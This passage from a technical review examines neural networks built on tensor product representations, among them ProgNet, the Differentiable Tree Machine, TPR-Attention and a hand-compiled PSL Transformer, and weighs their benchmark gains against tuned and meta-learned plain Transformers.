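ProgNet, originally called TP-N2F, also starts from known structure, but the structure is in the output. In *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) designed it to turn a problem in English into a program that solves it. In one example, the problem is to find a number, given that 60% of it minus 20 is 88. The correct program adds 20 and 88, divides 60 by 100, and divides the first result by the second to get 180.

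ProgNet writes such a program one command at a time, each with an operation and its arguments, whereas an ordinary network writes it one symbol at a time. ProgNet first reads the problem with two LSTMs, one choosing a filler for each word and the other a role. The full tensor products of these filler-role pairs add up to a TPR of the problem. A small network turns this TPR into the starting state for a third LSTM, which produces the commands.

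For a command with operation $o$ and arguments $a_1$ and $a_2$, the network should produce the TPR

$$a_1\otimes o\otimes p_1+a_2\otimes o\otimes p_2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are vectors for first and second place. An argument's role, such as "first argument of add", is therefore itself a combination of an operation and a place. The network decodes the command in two steps. It first unbinds the two places, which leaves $a_1\otimes o$ and $a_2\otimes o$. From the sum of these it computes an unbinding vector for the operation, which identifies the operation and also extracts the two arguments. The completed command then becomes part of the input for the next step.

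Nothing forces the third LSTM to produce a TPR, but Chen and colleagues proved that if the decoding steps yield the correct symbols, its output must equal the required TPR plus a remainder that unbinding turns into zero. This follows from how the network decodes the output, so it would hold even if the network had memorised its programs. The proof therefore doesn't show whether the network can handle new problems, which has to be tested by experiment.

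The first experiment used MathQA, a set of about 37,000 maths problems. ProgNet produced exactly the right sequence of operations for 71.89% of the test problems. The published baseline, an LSTM, had scored 59.4%, but Chen and colleagues raised this to 66.97% by searching for better training settings. Tuning the old network therefore gained 7.6 points, and the TPR design added 4.9. When they ran the programs and checked the answers, ProgNet led the tuned baseline by only about 2 points (55.95% to 54.0%). This second measure is limited because even the reference program gives the wrong answer for about 30% of the dataset.

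On AlgoLisp, where the task is to write programs in Lisp, ProgNet passed all the test cases for 84.02% of problems, compared with 67.54% for an LSTM with attention. ProgNet's TPR encoder and TPR decoder both contributed to the gain. When an ordinary LSTM replaced the decoder, the score was 72.28%, and when one replaced the encoder, it was 75.31%. ProgNet also correctly wrote a 55-command program that the LSTM got wrong.

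However, a rival system called SAPS scored 83.80% with a decoder that builds programs as trees and had been pretrained on programs. ProgNet therefore beat an unstructured network by 16 points and a differently structured one by 0.2. This is good evidence that a network benefits from information about the structure of programs, but weak evidence that the information has to take the form of a TPR. Besides using binding, ProgNet's decoder takes fewer steps than an LSTM to write a program, and it can never put an argument where an operation belongs. Because the comparison replaced the whole decoder, it can't separate these advantages from the effect of binding.

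### Captions and summaries

CaptionNet is the nickname for two models that write captions for photographs. *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (Huang, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) describes the first. One LSTM maintains a matrix for the planned sentence, and another produces an unbinding vector for each word. Multiplying the matrix by the unbinding vector gives the vector for the next word. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the model scored 0.909 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions for the same image. An LSTM baseline with the same image features scored 0.889. *Attentive Tensor Product Learning* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) describes the second model, which uses attention to compute the matrix and the unbinding vectors. It scored 1.013, and the strongest baseline, SCN-LSTM, scored 1.012.

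SummaryNet is a modified TP-Transformer that writes summaries. In *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) had each head choose its role from a learned dictionary of 50 vectors, whereas the original TP-Transformer could produce any role vector. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, SummaryNet scored 35.84 and a plain Transformer 34.46. SummaryNet also scored 0.8 higher on how-to guides and 0.35 higher on scientific papers, but 0.2 lower on news from CNN and the Daily Mail. Human judges compared 120 pairs of summaries for the how-to guides and 120 for the BBC articles. They preferred SummaryNet's summary 59 times and the Transformer's 43 times for the how-to guides, and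 SummaryNet's 52 times and the Transformer's 48 times for the BBC articles. The remaining pairs were ties or had no agreed winner.

The 2022 article says that both CaptionNet and SummaryNet set a new state of the art, but the original papers support a weaker claim. The second captioning model's designers acknowledged that newer systems scored higher, mainly because of better image features, direct training on measures such as CIDEr, and combinations of several LSTMs. They argued that improving the LSTM at the core of these systems would still be valuable. Jiang and colleagues compared SummaryNet only with a plain Transformer and the original TP-Transformer, and trained all three from scratch. By 2021, leading language systems were first trained on large amounts of general text, so this comparison couldn't show that SummaryNet was the best summariser available.

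### What the comparisons controlled for

Taken together, the scores vary a great deal with the choice of task and baseline:

| Model (nickname) | Task and measure | Baseline | Baseline's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First captioning model (CaptionNet) | Captions, CIDEr | LSTM | 0.889 | 0.909 |
| Second captioning model (CaptionNet) | Captions, CIDEr | SCN-LSTM | 1.012 | 1.013 |
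| TPR-RNN (StoryNet) | Story questions, average error | Later Differentiable Neural Computer | 6.4% | 1.34% |
| TP-Transformer (NECSTransformer) | Maths, same range | Transformer | 79.54% | 81.92% |
| TP-Transformer (NECSTransformer) | Maths, outside the range | Transformer | 53.28% | 54.67% |
| TP-N2F (ProgNet) | Maths programs, exact operations | Tuned LSTM | 66.97% | 71.89% |
| TP-N2F (ProgNet) | Lisp programs, all tests passed | LSTM with attention | 67.54% | 84.02% |
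| TP-N2F (ProgNet) | Lisp programs, all tests passed | SAPS | 83.80% | 84.02% |
| TP-Transformer with role dictionary (SummaryNet) | BBC summaries, ROUGE-1 | Transformer | 34.46 | 35.84 |
| TP-Transformer with role dictionary (SummaryNet) | CNN and Daily Mail summaries, ROUGE-1 | Transformer | 41.22 | 41.01 |
| TP-Transformer | Copying digits, perfect runs out of 100 | Transformer | about a third | over two thirds |

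Only some of these comparisons isolate the effect of TPRs. The maths experiment controlled for network size by including the smaller versions B and C. In the summarisation experiment, the layers were equally wide, so SummaryNet had extra weights for its roles. But the original TP-Transformer also has extra weights, and it came last on all four datasets, so size alone can't explain SummaryNet's gains.

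Tuning is a greater worry, because the MathQA baseline gained more from better settings than ProgNet gained from TPRs. Chen and colleagues deserve credit for tuning the baseline, since comparing against the published one would have made their design appear to add 12.5 points. For the story questions, by contrast, the baseline scores came from earlier publications. The Transformer experiments also didn't try other position encodings, so they can't show whether one would have let a plain Transformer close the gap.

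Task-specific design explains much of the rest. The clearest gains came where designers built the form of the problem into the network, as with a memory for facts about people and places or a decoder for commands with arguments. The TP-Transformer, which makes no such assumptions about its task, gained 2.4 points in mathematics, or 1 point when compared with a model of nearly equal size. Smolensky and colleagues see using prior knowledge as a strength, because linguists and computer scientists have already described the structure of many tasks in symbolic terms, and TPRs can put that knowledge into a network that still learns from examples. This is a good argument for using TPRs on tasks whose structure is known, but it doesn't show that they would help a general-purpose model, which has to work with structures that nobody specified in advance.

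### Why the gains in language were modest

Smolensky and colleagues themselves called the second generation's gains in language processing "relatively modest". They attributed this to the networks' lack of a bias towards using the separation of fillers from roles, the ability to put one TPR inside another, and optimisation. In linguistics, their theory had been most successful when it treated a grammatical expression as the one that best satisfies many competing constraints, as in the Harmony account of French liaison. Second-generation networks have no built-in process that searches for the best-scoring structure. Smolensky and colleagues hoped that adding one would help language technology as much as it had helped linguistic theory.

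SummaryNet suggests a different problem, concerning the Continuity Principle. The original TP-Transformer, whose role vectors vary freely, did worse than a plain Transformer on all four summarisation datasets. The version with a dictionary of 50 role vectors did better on three of them. Its heads could blend these vectors in any proportion, but in over 90% of cases they gave more than 98% of the weight to one vector. Jiang and colleagues concluded that continuous roles don't suit summarisation.

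Besides the dictionary, SummaryNet adds an unbound copy of the filler to each product, which keeps the content intact if the role vector distorts it. The comparison therefore can't show that nearly discrete roles caused the improvement. The fillers also remained continuous, so the network still partly followed the principle. But the best results in language came from nearly discrete roles, and none of these experiments tested whether half-filled roles like those in the "petit ami" account are useful to an AI system.

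Another explanation is that ordinary networks form TPR-like vectors during training, as McCoy and colleagues found. If a plain Transformer already learns to encode roles and fillers, building them in would save some training but add little new ability. This fits the copying experiment, where the TP-Transformer learned from far fewer examples but the plain Transformer also handled the withheld combinations well. It fits the other scores only partly, because both the largest gains and the smallest, in captioning, were over recurrent networks.

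If the second generation fell short because it was incomplete, networks that process TPRs more fully should outperform plain Transformers by a wider margin. If instead plain Transformers already learn most of the useful structure, the margin should stay small wherever training data is plentiful, and built-in TPRs should help mainly when examples are scarce or important combinations are missing from the training data.

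## How far has the planned third generation come?

In 2022, Smolensky and colleagues listed three things that the second generation lacked and the third should add:

1. a bias towards processing that uses the separation of fillers from roles
2. operations on structures nested inside other structures
3. processing as optimisation, in which a network settles on the vector that best satisfies many competing constraints.

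Researchers have since built small prototypes for the bias and for nesting, but hardly anything for optimisation. Smolensky and others have also programmed a Transformer by hand to process symbols, a project that was not on the list.

### Attention that reads by role

Nothing forces the later layers of a second-generation network to use the separation of fillers from roles. In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) propose one remedy, a layer that must unbind a filler before processing it. They work at Université Laval and the Mila institute in Quebec, outside the group that wrote the 2022 list.

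Their network represents an object as a TPR whose roles are properties and whose fillers are the values of those properties. A yellow triangle, for example, is

$$\text{yellow}\otimes\text{colour}+\text{triangle}\otimes\text{shape}$$

The role vectors are orthogonal, so unbinding causes no intrusions. The memory is the sum of each object's tensor product with itself, $\sum_t O_t\otimes O_t$. One copy of the object is used to find it and the other to read it.

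Suppose the memory holds a yellow triangle and a red square, and an attention head needs the shape of the yellow object. The head works in three steps:

1. Match: it unbinds the colour from the first copy of each object and measures how similar it is to "yellow". The memory returns the second copies, each multiplied by its similarity. If the vectors for yellow and red are at right angles, the similarities are 1 and 0, and only the yellow triangle remains.
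2. Extract: it unbinds the shape from the result, which gives "triangle".
3. Rebind: it multiplies "triangle" by a learned matrix $H$ and binds the product to a new role.

With $c_t$ and $s_t$ for the colour and shape of object $t$, and $r$ for the new role, the head's output is

$$\sum_t(\text{yellow}\cdot c_t)\,(H s_t)\otimes r$$

The bias comes from the position of $H$ in this formula. $H$ acts on the shape alone, so whatever the network learns to do with "square" applies to squares of every colour. In ordinary attention, the learned matrices act on an object's whole vector, where shape and colour may be mixed.

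Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz tested the layer on descriptions of simple shapes. The network receives two objects and the name of a property, and must return the first object with that property taken from the second. Given a green square, a red heart and "colour", it should return a red square. They withheld red squares from training in one experiment, squares on the right-hand side in another, and large objects on the right-hand side in a third. In testing, the withheld combination appeared in the first object, in the second object, or only in the correct output.

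Neurocompositional Computing compares one layer of TPR-Attention with one layer of ordinary attention and with a one-layer ResNet, a standard network that adds a correction to its input. All three could copy the first object and change only part of it. TPR-Attention had the lowest error in every test, averaged over five training runs. But the results are curves of average error, so they don't show how often the output was right.

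The task also suits the layer very well. The layer adds and subtracts filler-role pairs, and the correct output is the first object minus one such pair, plus the corresponding pair from the second object. The network finds each object by an identifying tag, so the experiments test extracting and rebinding, but not finding an object by its properties, which the yellow triangle example requires.

A harder set of tests adds a component to each object that depends on a combination of two properties. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz consider these their most important results, because earlier networks had struggled when properties interact. But the component added for shape and colour is a separate random vector for each pairing. If red squares are missing from training and neither input is a red square, the network has no way to infer the random vector for red squares. TPR-Attention's lower error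 in that case can't mean that it inferred the interaction.

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz acknowledge other limits. They used only a few properties and supplied them by hand instead of having the network find them in an image. The advantage might also disappear when several layers are stacked. The results show that the bias can be built and that it helps in a favourable case.

### Taking trees apart and rebuilding them

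Smolensky proved in 2012 that multiplying a TPR by a matrix can take a tree apart and reassemble it in a new arrangement, but a designer had to choose the steps. In *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (2023), Soulos, Hu and colleagues introduced the Differentiable Tree Machine, which learns the steps from examples.

The machine has an interpreter, an agent and a memory that stores trees. The interpreter can take the left part of a tree, take the right part, or join two trees under a new top node, which may have its own label. Each operation is a matrix calculation that training doesn't change. The agent is a Transformer that selects at each step which operation to use on which trees in memory. The machine adds each result to memory, and the last tree it produces is its output.

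Every position in a tree has its own role vector. Writing $r_{RL}$ for the position reached by going right and then left, the TPR of [un [lock able]] is

$$\text{un}\otimes r_L+\text{lock}\otimes r_{RL}+\text{able}\otimes r_{RR}$$

Taking the right part deletes everything that isn't on the right and removes the first R from each remaining path. Joining does the reverse, adding an L to the front of every path in one tree and an R to the front of every path in the other. A machine could therefore turn [un [lock able]] into [[un lock] able] in six steps:

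| Step | Operation | New tree | Its TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left part of the input | un | $\text{un}\otimes r_{top}$ |
| 2 | Right part of the input | [lock able] | $\text{lock}\otimes r_L+\text{able}\otimes r_R$ |
| 3 | Left part of tree 2 | lock | $\text{lock}\otimes r_{top}$ |
| 4 | Right part of tree 2 | able | $\text{able}\otimes r_{top}$ |
| 5 | Join trees 1 and 3 | [un lock] | $\text{un}\otimes r_L+\text{lock}\otimes r_R$ |
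| 6 | Join trees 5 and 4 | [[un lock] able] | $\text{un}\otimes r_{LL}+\text{lock}\otimes r_{LR}+\text{able}\otimes r_R$ |

These six steps do not depend on the particular words, so they would regroup any three parts, including whole phrases, as long as the trees stay within a maximum depth that the designer sets in advance. The tree machine therefore also has the bias that TPR-Attention was designed to provide.

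A learning algorithm can't make small changes to a discrete choice such as "take the left part", so the machine blends its options. If the agent gives a weight of 0.6 to the left part of [un [lock able]] and 0.4 to the right part, the result is

$$0.6\,\text{un}\otimes r_{top}+0.4\,\text{lock}\otimes r_L+0.4\,\text{able}\otimes r_R$$

This lets the algorithm adjust the choice gradually, even though it isn't a meaningful tree. Soulos and colleagues found that the weights drift towards 0 and 1 during training, although nothing explicitly pushes them there. When they used a training method that makes discrete choices from the start, average accuracy fell from 100% to below 10%, and in most versions to 0%. The drop may partly reflect the particular method, but it supports the claim that continuity helps a network learn structure. It isn't evidence that graded structure is useful in the finished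 system, which runs a nearly discrete program.

### New words and new positions

Soulos and colleagues tested the machine on artificial sentences in tree form. One task was to convert between active sentences and a logical notation, and two others involved passive sentences. Each task had 10,000 training examples. One test used adjectives that never appeared in training, and another used longer strings of adjectives, which put words in unfamiliar tree positions.

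On these three tasks, the machine scored 100% in both tests. The four comparison networks (a Transformer, an LSTM and two networks designed for trees) all scored 0% on new adjectives and at most 19% on new positions. A fourth task was to carry out a coded series of one to four left and right operations. On this task, the machine did slightly worse than the other networks on familiar material (95% against 100%) but much better on new material (93–94% against 47–74%).

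The 0% scores on new adjectives overstate the weakness of ordinary networks. An ordinary network has to produce each output word, and it was never trained to produce words that didn't occur in its training data. The tree machine only has to move the word's vector to another position. It treats the new adjective as a placeholder, which is all these tasks require.

The structural test is more informative because Soulos and colleagues also tested what caused the success. When they let training choose the matrices for the three operations instead of fixing them, accuracy on new adjectives stayed at 99%, but accuracy on new positions fell from 100% to 35%. The two comparison networks designed for trees also failed, even though they encode tree structure. These results support the diagnosis behind the 2022 list, that a network needs suitable operations as well as structured encodings.

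With only three operations, the machine also learned to add words that appear nowhere in its input, which its designers had not provided for. It had to add "was" and "by" to turn a logical formula into a passive sentence. To do this, it took the right part of a tree that had no right part, which gave an empty tree. It then joined two empty trees under a new node labelled with the missing word.

The design needed many weights, though, because the number of possible positions doubles with each level of depth. Most of the machine's 72 million weights were in a matrix that compressed the full grid for the agent. The input and output both had to be trees with the same vocabulary. According to *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024), the designer also had to fix the number of steps, between 12 and 28, and the machine used a separate Transformer layer for each step.

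### The sparse version

Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) made the method more efficient in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*. Their version stores only the filled positions, each as a number with a vector attached. The top node is number 1. When two trees are joined, the numbers in the left tree double, and those in the right tree double and increase by 1. In [un [lock able]], "un" is at 2, "lock" at 5 and "able" at 7.

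To take the right part, the machine keeps the odd position numbers above 1, halves them and rounds down. This puts "lock" at 2 and "able" at 3, which is the encoding of [lock able]. To take the left part, it keeps the even numbers and halves them, which puts "un" at 1. This simple arithmetic replaces the large matrices, while the attached vectors remain continuous.

The new version needs about 1 million weights instead of 72 million, mainly because it uses attention instead of the large matrix to summarise each tree. It also runs about 13 times as fast. But because of blending, a tree that is mostly "left part" still contains traces of every other option, and after many steps almost every position has something in it. Soulos and colleagues therefore kept only the 1,024 strongest positions. This cut memory use from 9.7 to 1.8 gigabytes and lowered accuracy on new tree positions from 100% to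 95%.

The sparse version also accepts ordinary sequences, treating each word as a one-node tree and joining these into larger trees. The next table compares it with a plain Transformer and with NQG, a hybrid in which a neural network learns a symbolic grammar. Each score is the best of five training runs, where available, so it reflects a design's best performance more than its typical performance.

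| Dataset | What is new in the test | Transformer | NQG | Sparse tree machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sentences and logic | Words absent from training | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Active sentences and logic | Tree positions absent from training | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Program translation | A third variable name | 3% | not tested | 61% |
| SCAN | A word seen in one training example | 8% | 100% | 99% |
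| SCAN | A word absent from training | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| SCAN | Longer sequences | 7% | 100% | 75% |
| SCAN | A withheld pattern of words | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| SCAN | Very different combinations of the same words | 2% | 100% | 3% |
| GeoQuery | Only the particular questions | 88% | 76% | 73% |
| GeoQuery | A withheld pattern of words | 79% | 62% | 20% |

The sparse machine did well on a wider range of tests than the Transformer or the hybrid, and only it could handle words absent from training. But it failed the SCAN test with very different combinations of the same words, which closely fits the definition of compositional generalisation. It scored 3%, about as badly as the Transformer, while the hybrid scored 100%.

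The 75% on longer sequences also depended on a parser that Soulos and colleagues wrote to turn SCAN's outputs into trees for training. When they instead placed the output symbols in a row at the bottom of a uniform tree, accuracy fell to 6%. The machine could extend a supplied structure to greater lengths, but it didn't learn that structure from the sequences.

GeoQuery, where the task is to turn English questions into database queries, was the only test with natural language. The sparse machine did worse than the Transformer even on the ordinary test. The training sets had only 440 to 600 examples, and Soulos and colleagues declined to draw firm conclusions from small differences on this dataset, but the gap on the withheld patterns was large, at 59 points. They suggest that the varied wording and scarce data made a compositional solution hard to find. They also warn that the agent, itself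 a Transformer, can fail in the same ways as other Transformers. The matrices guarantee that each operation is correct, but the agent still has to choose the right operations for an unfamiliar input.

### Little progress on optimisation

The plan for optimisation extends the Harmony account of grammar, in which the pronunciation used is the one with the highest Harmony. A third-generation network would select its internal vectors in the same way, so that each part of a structure could adjust to the others.

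Smolensky and colleagues cited only one initial step, a 2019 system by Lalisse and Smolensky that infers missing facts in a knowledge graph, a network of statements about people, places and things. The system's vector for a thing changes to fit the facts around it.

The planned third generation seems to have made little progress. ML Anthology's *Smolensky, Paul*, an index page of his machine-learning papers, lists four different papers from 2023 to 2025. Two describe the tree machines, one describes the hand-programmed Transformer, and the fourth, *TRA* (2025), changes standard attention to improve how Transformers handle inputs longer than those in training. None builds a network that searches for the vector with the highest Harmony. The index doesn't cover linguistics journals or work by other groups, so there may have been progress elsewhere.

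The gap may be partly due to how hard it is to find the state with the highest Harmony. Smolensky's 2012 method for finding it came without a guarantee. The tree machine avoids this search because its agent chooses a fixed number of operations and the machine returns the last result.

This gap matters for the whole proposal because graded structure should be most useful in optimisation. The half-present t of "petit ami", for example, affects pronunciation only through its contribution to Harmony. The tree machines can blend trees, but training leads them to stop. The prototypes have therefore advanced the Compositionality Principle much more than the Continuity Principle.

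### A Transformer written as a program

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing* describes the hand-programmed Transformer that rearranges a new sentence after one worked example. Smolensky and colleagues, who call this task templatic generation, first released the paper in October 2024 and published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in November 2025.

The worked example sets a pattern of fixed symbols and slots. If the example turns "x => y" into "y or not x", then "(u and v) => z" should become "z or not (u and v)". The answer may reorder or drop the contents of the slots. Knowledge of English shouldn't affect the answer. If the example turns "thrice x" into "x x", then "thrice a" should become "a a", even though "thrice" normally means three times.

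Smolensky and colleagues wrote the network's rules in PSL (Production System Language), a small programming language of their own. It is based on production systems, a long-standing type of symbolic AI in which every rule has a condition and an action. In PSL, the variables that a rule checks and sets belong to individual tokens.

Suppose the example turns "B C V D E" into "D E V B C", and the new input is "F G V J K L". V is a fixed symbol, and the strings on either side of it fill two slots. The program first labels every token with the part of the prompt it belongs to, its slot, and whether it starts that slot. It can then write the answer:

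1. The example answer begins with the second slot, so the program looks in the new input for the token that starts the second slot. It finds J and writes it.
2. It continues through the same slot, writing K and L.
3. In the example answer, V follows the second slot, so it writes V.
4. The first slot comes next, so it writes F and G.

The program needs 29 rules, and each layer of the Transformer carries out one of them. A rule's condition becomes a match between queries and keys, and its action becomes a value. In the first step, the query amounts to "new input, second slot, start", and only the key for J matches it. One compiler translates the rules into a simpler symbolic form, and a second turns that form into numerical weights. The result fits the TPR scheme, with the variables as roles and their current values as fillers.

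Other researchers introduced RASP, an earlier language for programming Transformers, in 2021. Its basic unit is a whole sequence of symbols, whereas a PSL rule can check several variables of a single token at once. Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into networks, can't translate some combinations of conditions that PSL's compilers can.

Unlike an ordinary Transformer, the compiled network uses all-or-none attention, has no feed-forward component, can run the same layers repeatedly, and passes a token's full set of variables to the next position instead of just the chosen word. A symbol can't occur in two different slots of its patterns, so an algebra example had to use several kinds of brackets and division signs. The patterns also have a fixed number of levels. Smolensky and colleagues left unlimited nesting to future work, so the program contributes little to the nesting part of the 2022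 plan.

### What it can compute and what training finds

Within these restrictions, the hand-programmed network answered all 1,000 prompts correctly in each of four tests: familiar kinds of prompt, new symbols, slots with seven symbols, and patterns with seven slots.

Smolensky and colleagues also trained several networks on about 280,000 examples of the task. The prompts had one, two or four slots with one, two or four symbols each. One small GPT-style Transformer scored 99.97% on the familiar kinds of prompt, but only 69% with seven symbols per slot and 22% with seven slots. It scored under 1% with symbols that had appeared in training only in very simple prompts, which asked for a single symbol to be repeated. Training had apparently tied the procedure to particular symbols, which the PSL program avoids.

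The gap illustrates a limit that Smolensky and colleagues state. Their work concerns "computability, and not learnability". It shows that suitable weights exist for a modified Transformer, but doesn't explain how training might find them. The gap doesn't prove that an ordinary Transformer could have done better with other weights, because the two networks have different designs.

The same limit applies to their most general result. They proved that PSL is Turing universal, meaning that it can in principle express any computation a computer can carry out. In the proof, PSL imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token stands for a square of the tape. Five rules write the new symbol, move the machine's position left or right, erase the old position marker, and pass the machine's new state to every square. In one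 version, the prompt contains both the program and the data, and the network needs only five layers, which it runs as often as necessary. Ordinary language models don't work this way, since they have a fixed number of layers and can't rewrite earlier tokens. The proof also doesn't establish how fast such a network would run.

The language-model scores in the 2024 version are now more than two years old. Between 23 September and 6 October 2024, Smolensky and colleagues gave each model 100 prompts with meaningless symbols. GPT-4 did best with 75%, followed by Llama 3.1 405B with 60% and GPT-4o with 57%. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 48%. Oddly, o1-preview, a model designed for reasoning, scored only 18%. With so few prompts, GPT-4's score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The task was difficult for the language models of autumn 2024, but we can't infer from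 these scores how the models of late 2026 would do.

### Small models, trained from scratch

The original tree machine is the largest trained model among these prototypes, with 72 million weights. Its more capable successor has about 1 million. By comparison, GPT-OSS-20b, in which McCoy and colleagues found TPR-like vectors, has around 20 billion. The hand-programmed Transformer is larger than the tree machines, with about 15 million entries in a single weight matrix, but a compiler set all of them.

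None of these papers reports a version trained on large amounts of general text or used in a product by a leading AI developer. Microsoft Research contributed to the tree machines and the hand-programmed Transformer, so the ideas did have support from a large company.

The small size was partly deliberate. Soulos and colleagues trained their networks from scratch to measure the effect of the design, not of general training data. But in the 2023 paper they also hoped that the tree machine would scale up to language modelling. The sparse version has since removed much of the memory problem, but ordinary text comes without trees, so they still have to be found. When the sparse machine had to learn SCAN without a parser's help, it did no better on longer sequences than a plain Transformer.

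## Does built-in structure generalise better than scale and training?

The "robust" AI that Smolensky and colleagues promised could be robust in three ways. It might learn from fewer examples, handle combinations missing from its training data, or keep working when its input is noisy or deliberately misleading. A network can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might copy unfamiliar sequences of digits perfectly and still fail when a stray word appears in a sentence.

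Researchers working with TPRs have tested the first two. In the copying experiment, the TP-Transformer needed about a tenth as many training examples as the other networks. That experiment, the StoryNet test with withheld names, and the tests of the tree machines all measured performance on new combinations. But they used clean inputs, so they don't show whether TPRs protect a network against noise or attack.

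The networks with built-in structure usually handled new combinations better than the plain networks they were compared with. But plain networks can improve through better settings, a different kind of training, or more data and weights. If these changes achieve the same result, built-in structure is only one option among several, and its value depends on what the alternatives require.

### Better settings for plain Transformers

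The networks that made mistakes with "hedgehog" as an object were tested on COGS, a 2020 benchmark by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen. Given "The puppy slept", a network has to produce a logical formula that identifies a puppy and makes it the agent of the sleeping. Of the 21 kinds of new combination in the test, 18 involve new uses of words, as with "hedgehog", and three involve new or more complex sentence structures. Scores on COGS depend heavily on settings. Kim and Linzen's plain Transformer was almost perfect on ordinary test sentences but scored only 35% on the new combinations.

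Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, traced most of this failure to the training settings. Kim and Linzen had stopped training when the network no longer improved on ordinary sentences. Networks soon reach nearly 100% on those, so one can't tell from this score whether they are still getting better at new combinations. When Csordás and colleagues trained for longer, the score on new combinations rose to 65%. Further adjustments, such as scaling the vectors for words and positions differently, raised it to 81%. The original setup was also very unstable, and changing only the random seed, from 1 to 2, lowered its score to 2.5%.

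For longer sequences, the encoding of position made the biggest difference. If every position has its own fixed vector, a network can learn that outputs always end by a certain position. A relative encoding represents how far apart two tokens are. Csordás and colleagues tried both on SCAN, using a Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. After training on outputs of up to 26 actions, the Transformer scored 21% on longer outputs when it used fixed position vectors and 100% when it used a relative encoding.

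However, the best score was only 20% with SCAN's original limit of 22 actions. About 80% of the test commands at that limit contain combinations that are missing from the training data, so a network that handled the extra length but none of the missing combinations would score about 20%. The sparse tree machine reached 75% on SCAN's longer sequences with a parser's help, so built-in structure did better than tuning here.

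Tuning also made almost no difference on the hardest part of CFQ, a test in which networks turn English questions into database queries. Its designers chose training and test questions that combine the same basic elements in ways as different as possible. The tuned Transformers averaged 20%, compared with 19% for an earlier one.

These older scores come from small networks trained from scratch, which are very different from today's language models, but they affect how we should read the second-generation experiments from the same period. The COGS baseline gained 46 points without any new component, which is more than most TPR networks gained over their baselines. The difference did not show up on ordinary test data, where all the networks did equally well. A comparison between a TPR network and a plain one is therefore convincing only if researchers have tuned both to handle new combinations.

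### Practice at learning new words

Another approach keeps the plain Transformer and changes its training. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard Transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 short episodes. Each episode has its own miniature language with randomly generated rules. The network receives up to 14 worked examples in that language and has to carry out new instructions. Because word meanings change between episodes, memorising them doesn't help, and the network must learn to infer them from the examples. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning.

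In the main test language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words are functions. "Blicket" alternates its neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Anyone who understands these rules can work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the new instructions correctly. The network got 82.4% right when it sampled its answers according to their probabilities. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. Lake and Baroni deliberately included typical human errors in the training answers at about the human rate, so the match with human scores is less impressive than it looks. The network from the best of ten training runs was right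 every time when it gave its most probable answer, which is a more telling result.

Lake and Baroni then adapted the method to SCAN and COGS by repeatedly swapping the meanings of words during training. The error rates fell dramatically:

| Test | Error with ordinary training | Error with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" seen only on its own | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
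| SCAN, new combinations with "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

A plain Transformer with no built-in symbolic structure solved the "jump" test, which had been the most striking failure of the 2017 recurrent networks. However, the method had an error rate of 100% on SCAN's longer sequences and on each of the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

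Meta-learning may therefore have improved the overall COGS score very little. If all 21 kinds of combination count equally, an error rate of 0.87% on 18 of them and 100% on the other three gives an overall score of about 85%, only 4 points above the tuned Transformer. Nearly all the remaining errors would concern sentence structure. TPRs should help most with these errors, because they can encode where one phrase sits inside another. A TPR network's score on these three kinds would therefore be more informative than its score on the whole test.

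Lake and Baroni attribute the failures to new kinds of episode. Meta-learning prepares a network for instructions it has never met, but only if the episode as a whole resembles those it practised on.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) that even the successes depend on this resemblance. They looked at the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network. In 179 of them, the set of functions had already appeared in training, if we ignore the choice of words and colours. The network might therefore have memorised sets of functions and used the examples only to match words to functions.

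They also ran the trained network ten times on every instruction and looked at its three worst episodes, where it answered 41%, 52% and 54% correctly. In the worst one, it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "thrice". The examples used the "twice" word only once, but included several clear uses of the "thrice" word. Woydt and colleagues think a systematic reasoner would at least have suspected that the two words differed. Elsewhere, the network grouped the same pattern of words in different ways depending on the colours involved.

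The overlap between episodes is a stronger objection than the results on the worst three of 200 episodes. Selecting the worst cases makes any system look bad, and the human participants also got about a fifth of their answers wrong. Even with the overlap, the result is more than rote learning, because a network that has memorised the functions must still attach new words to them and apply them in new combinations, which the 2017 networks could not do. Meta-learning thus produced some compositional generalisation, limited by the variety of the training episodes.

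These episodes are artificial, but Russin and colleagues suggest that training a language model on a large body of text is also a kind of meta-learning. Documents often introduce unfamiliar names and terms and then use them again, so a model that can pick up a new word from its context will make better predictions. If Russin and colleagues are right, large language models acquire some of this ability without anyone designing episodes for them.

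### Bigger networks and more varied data

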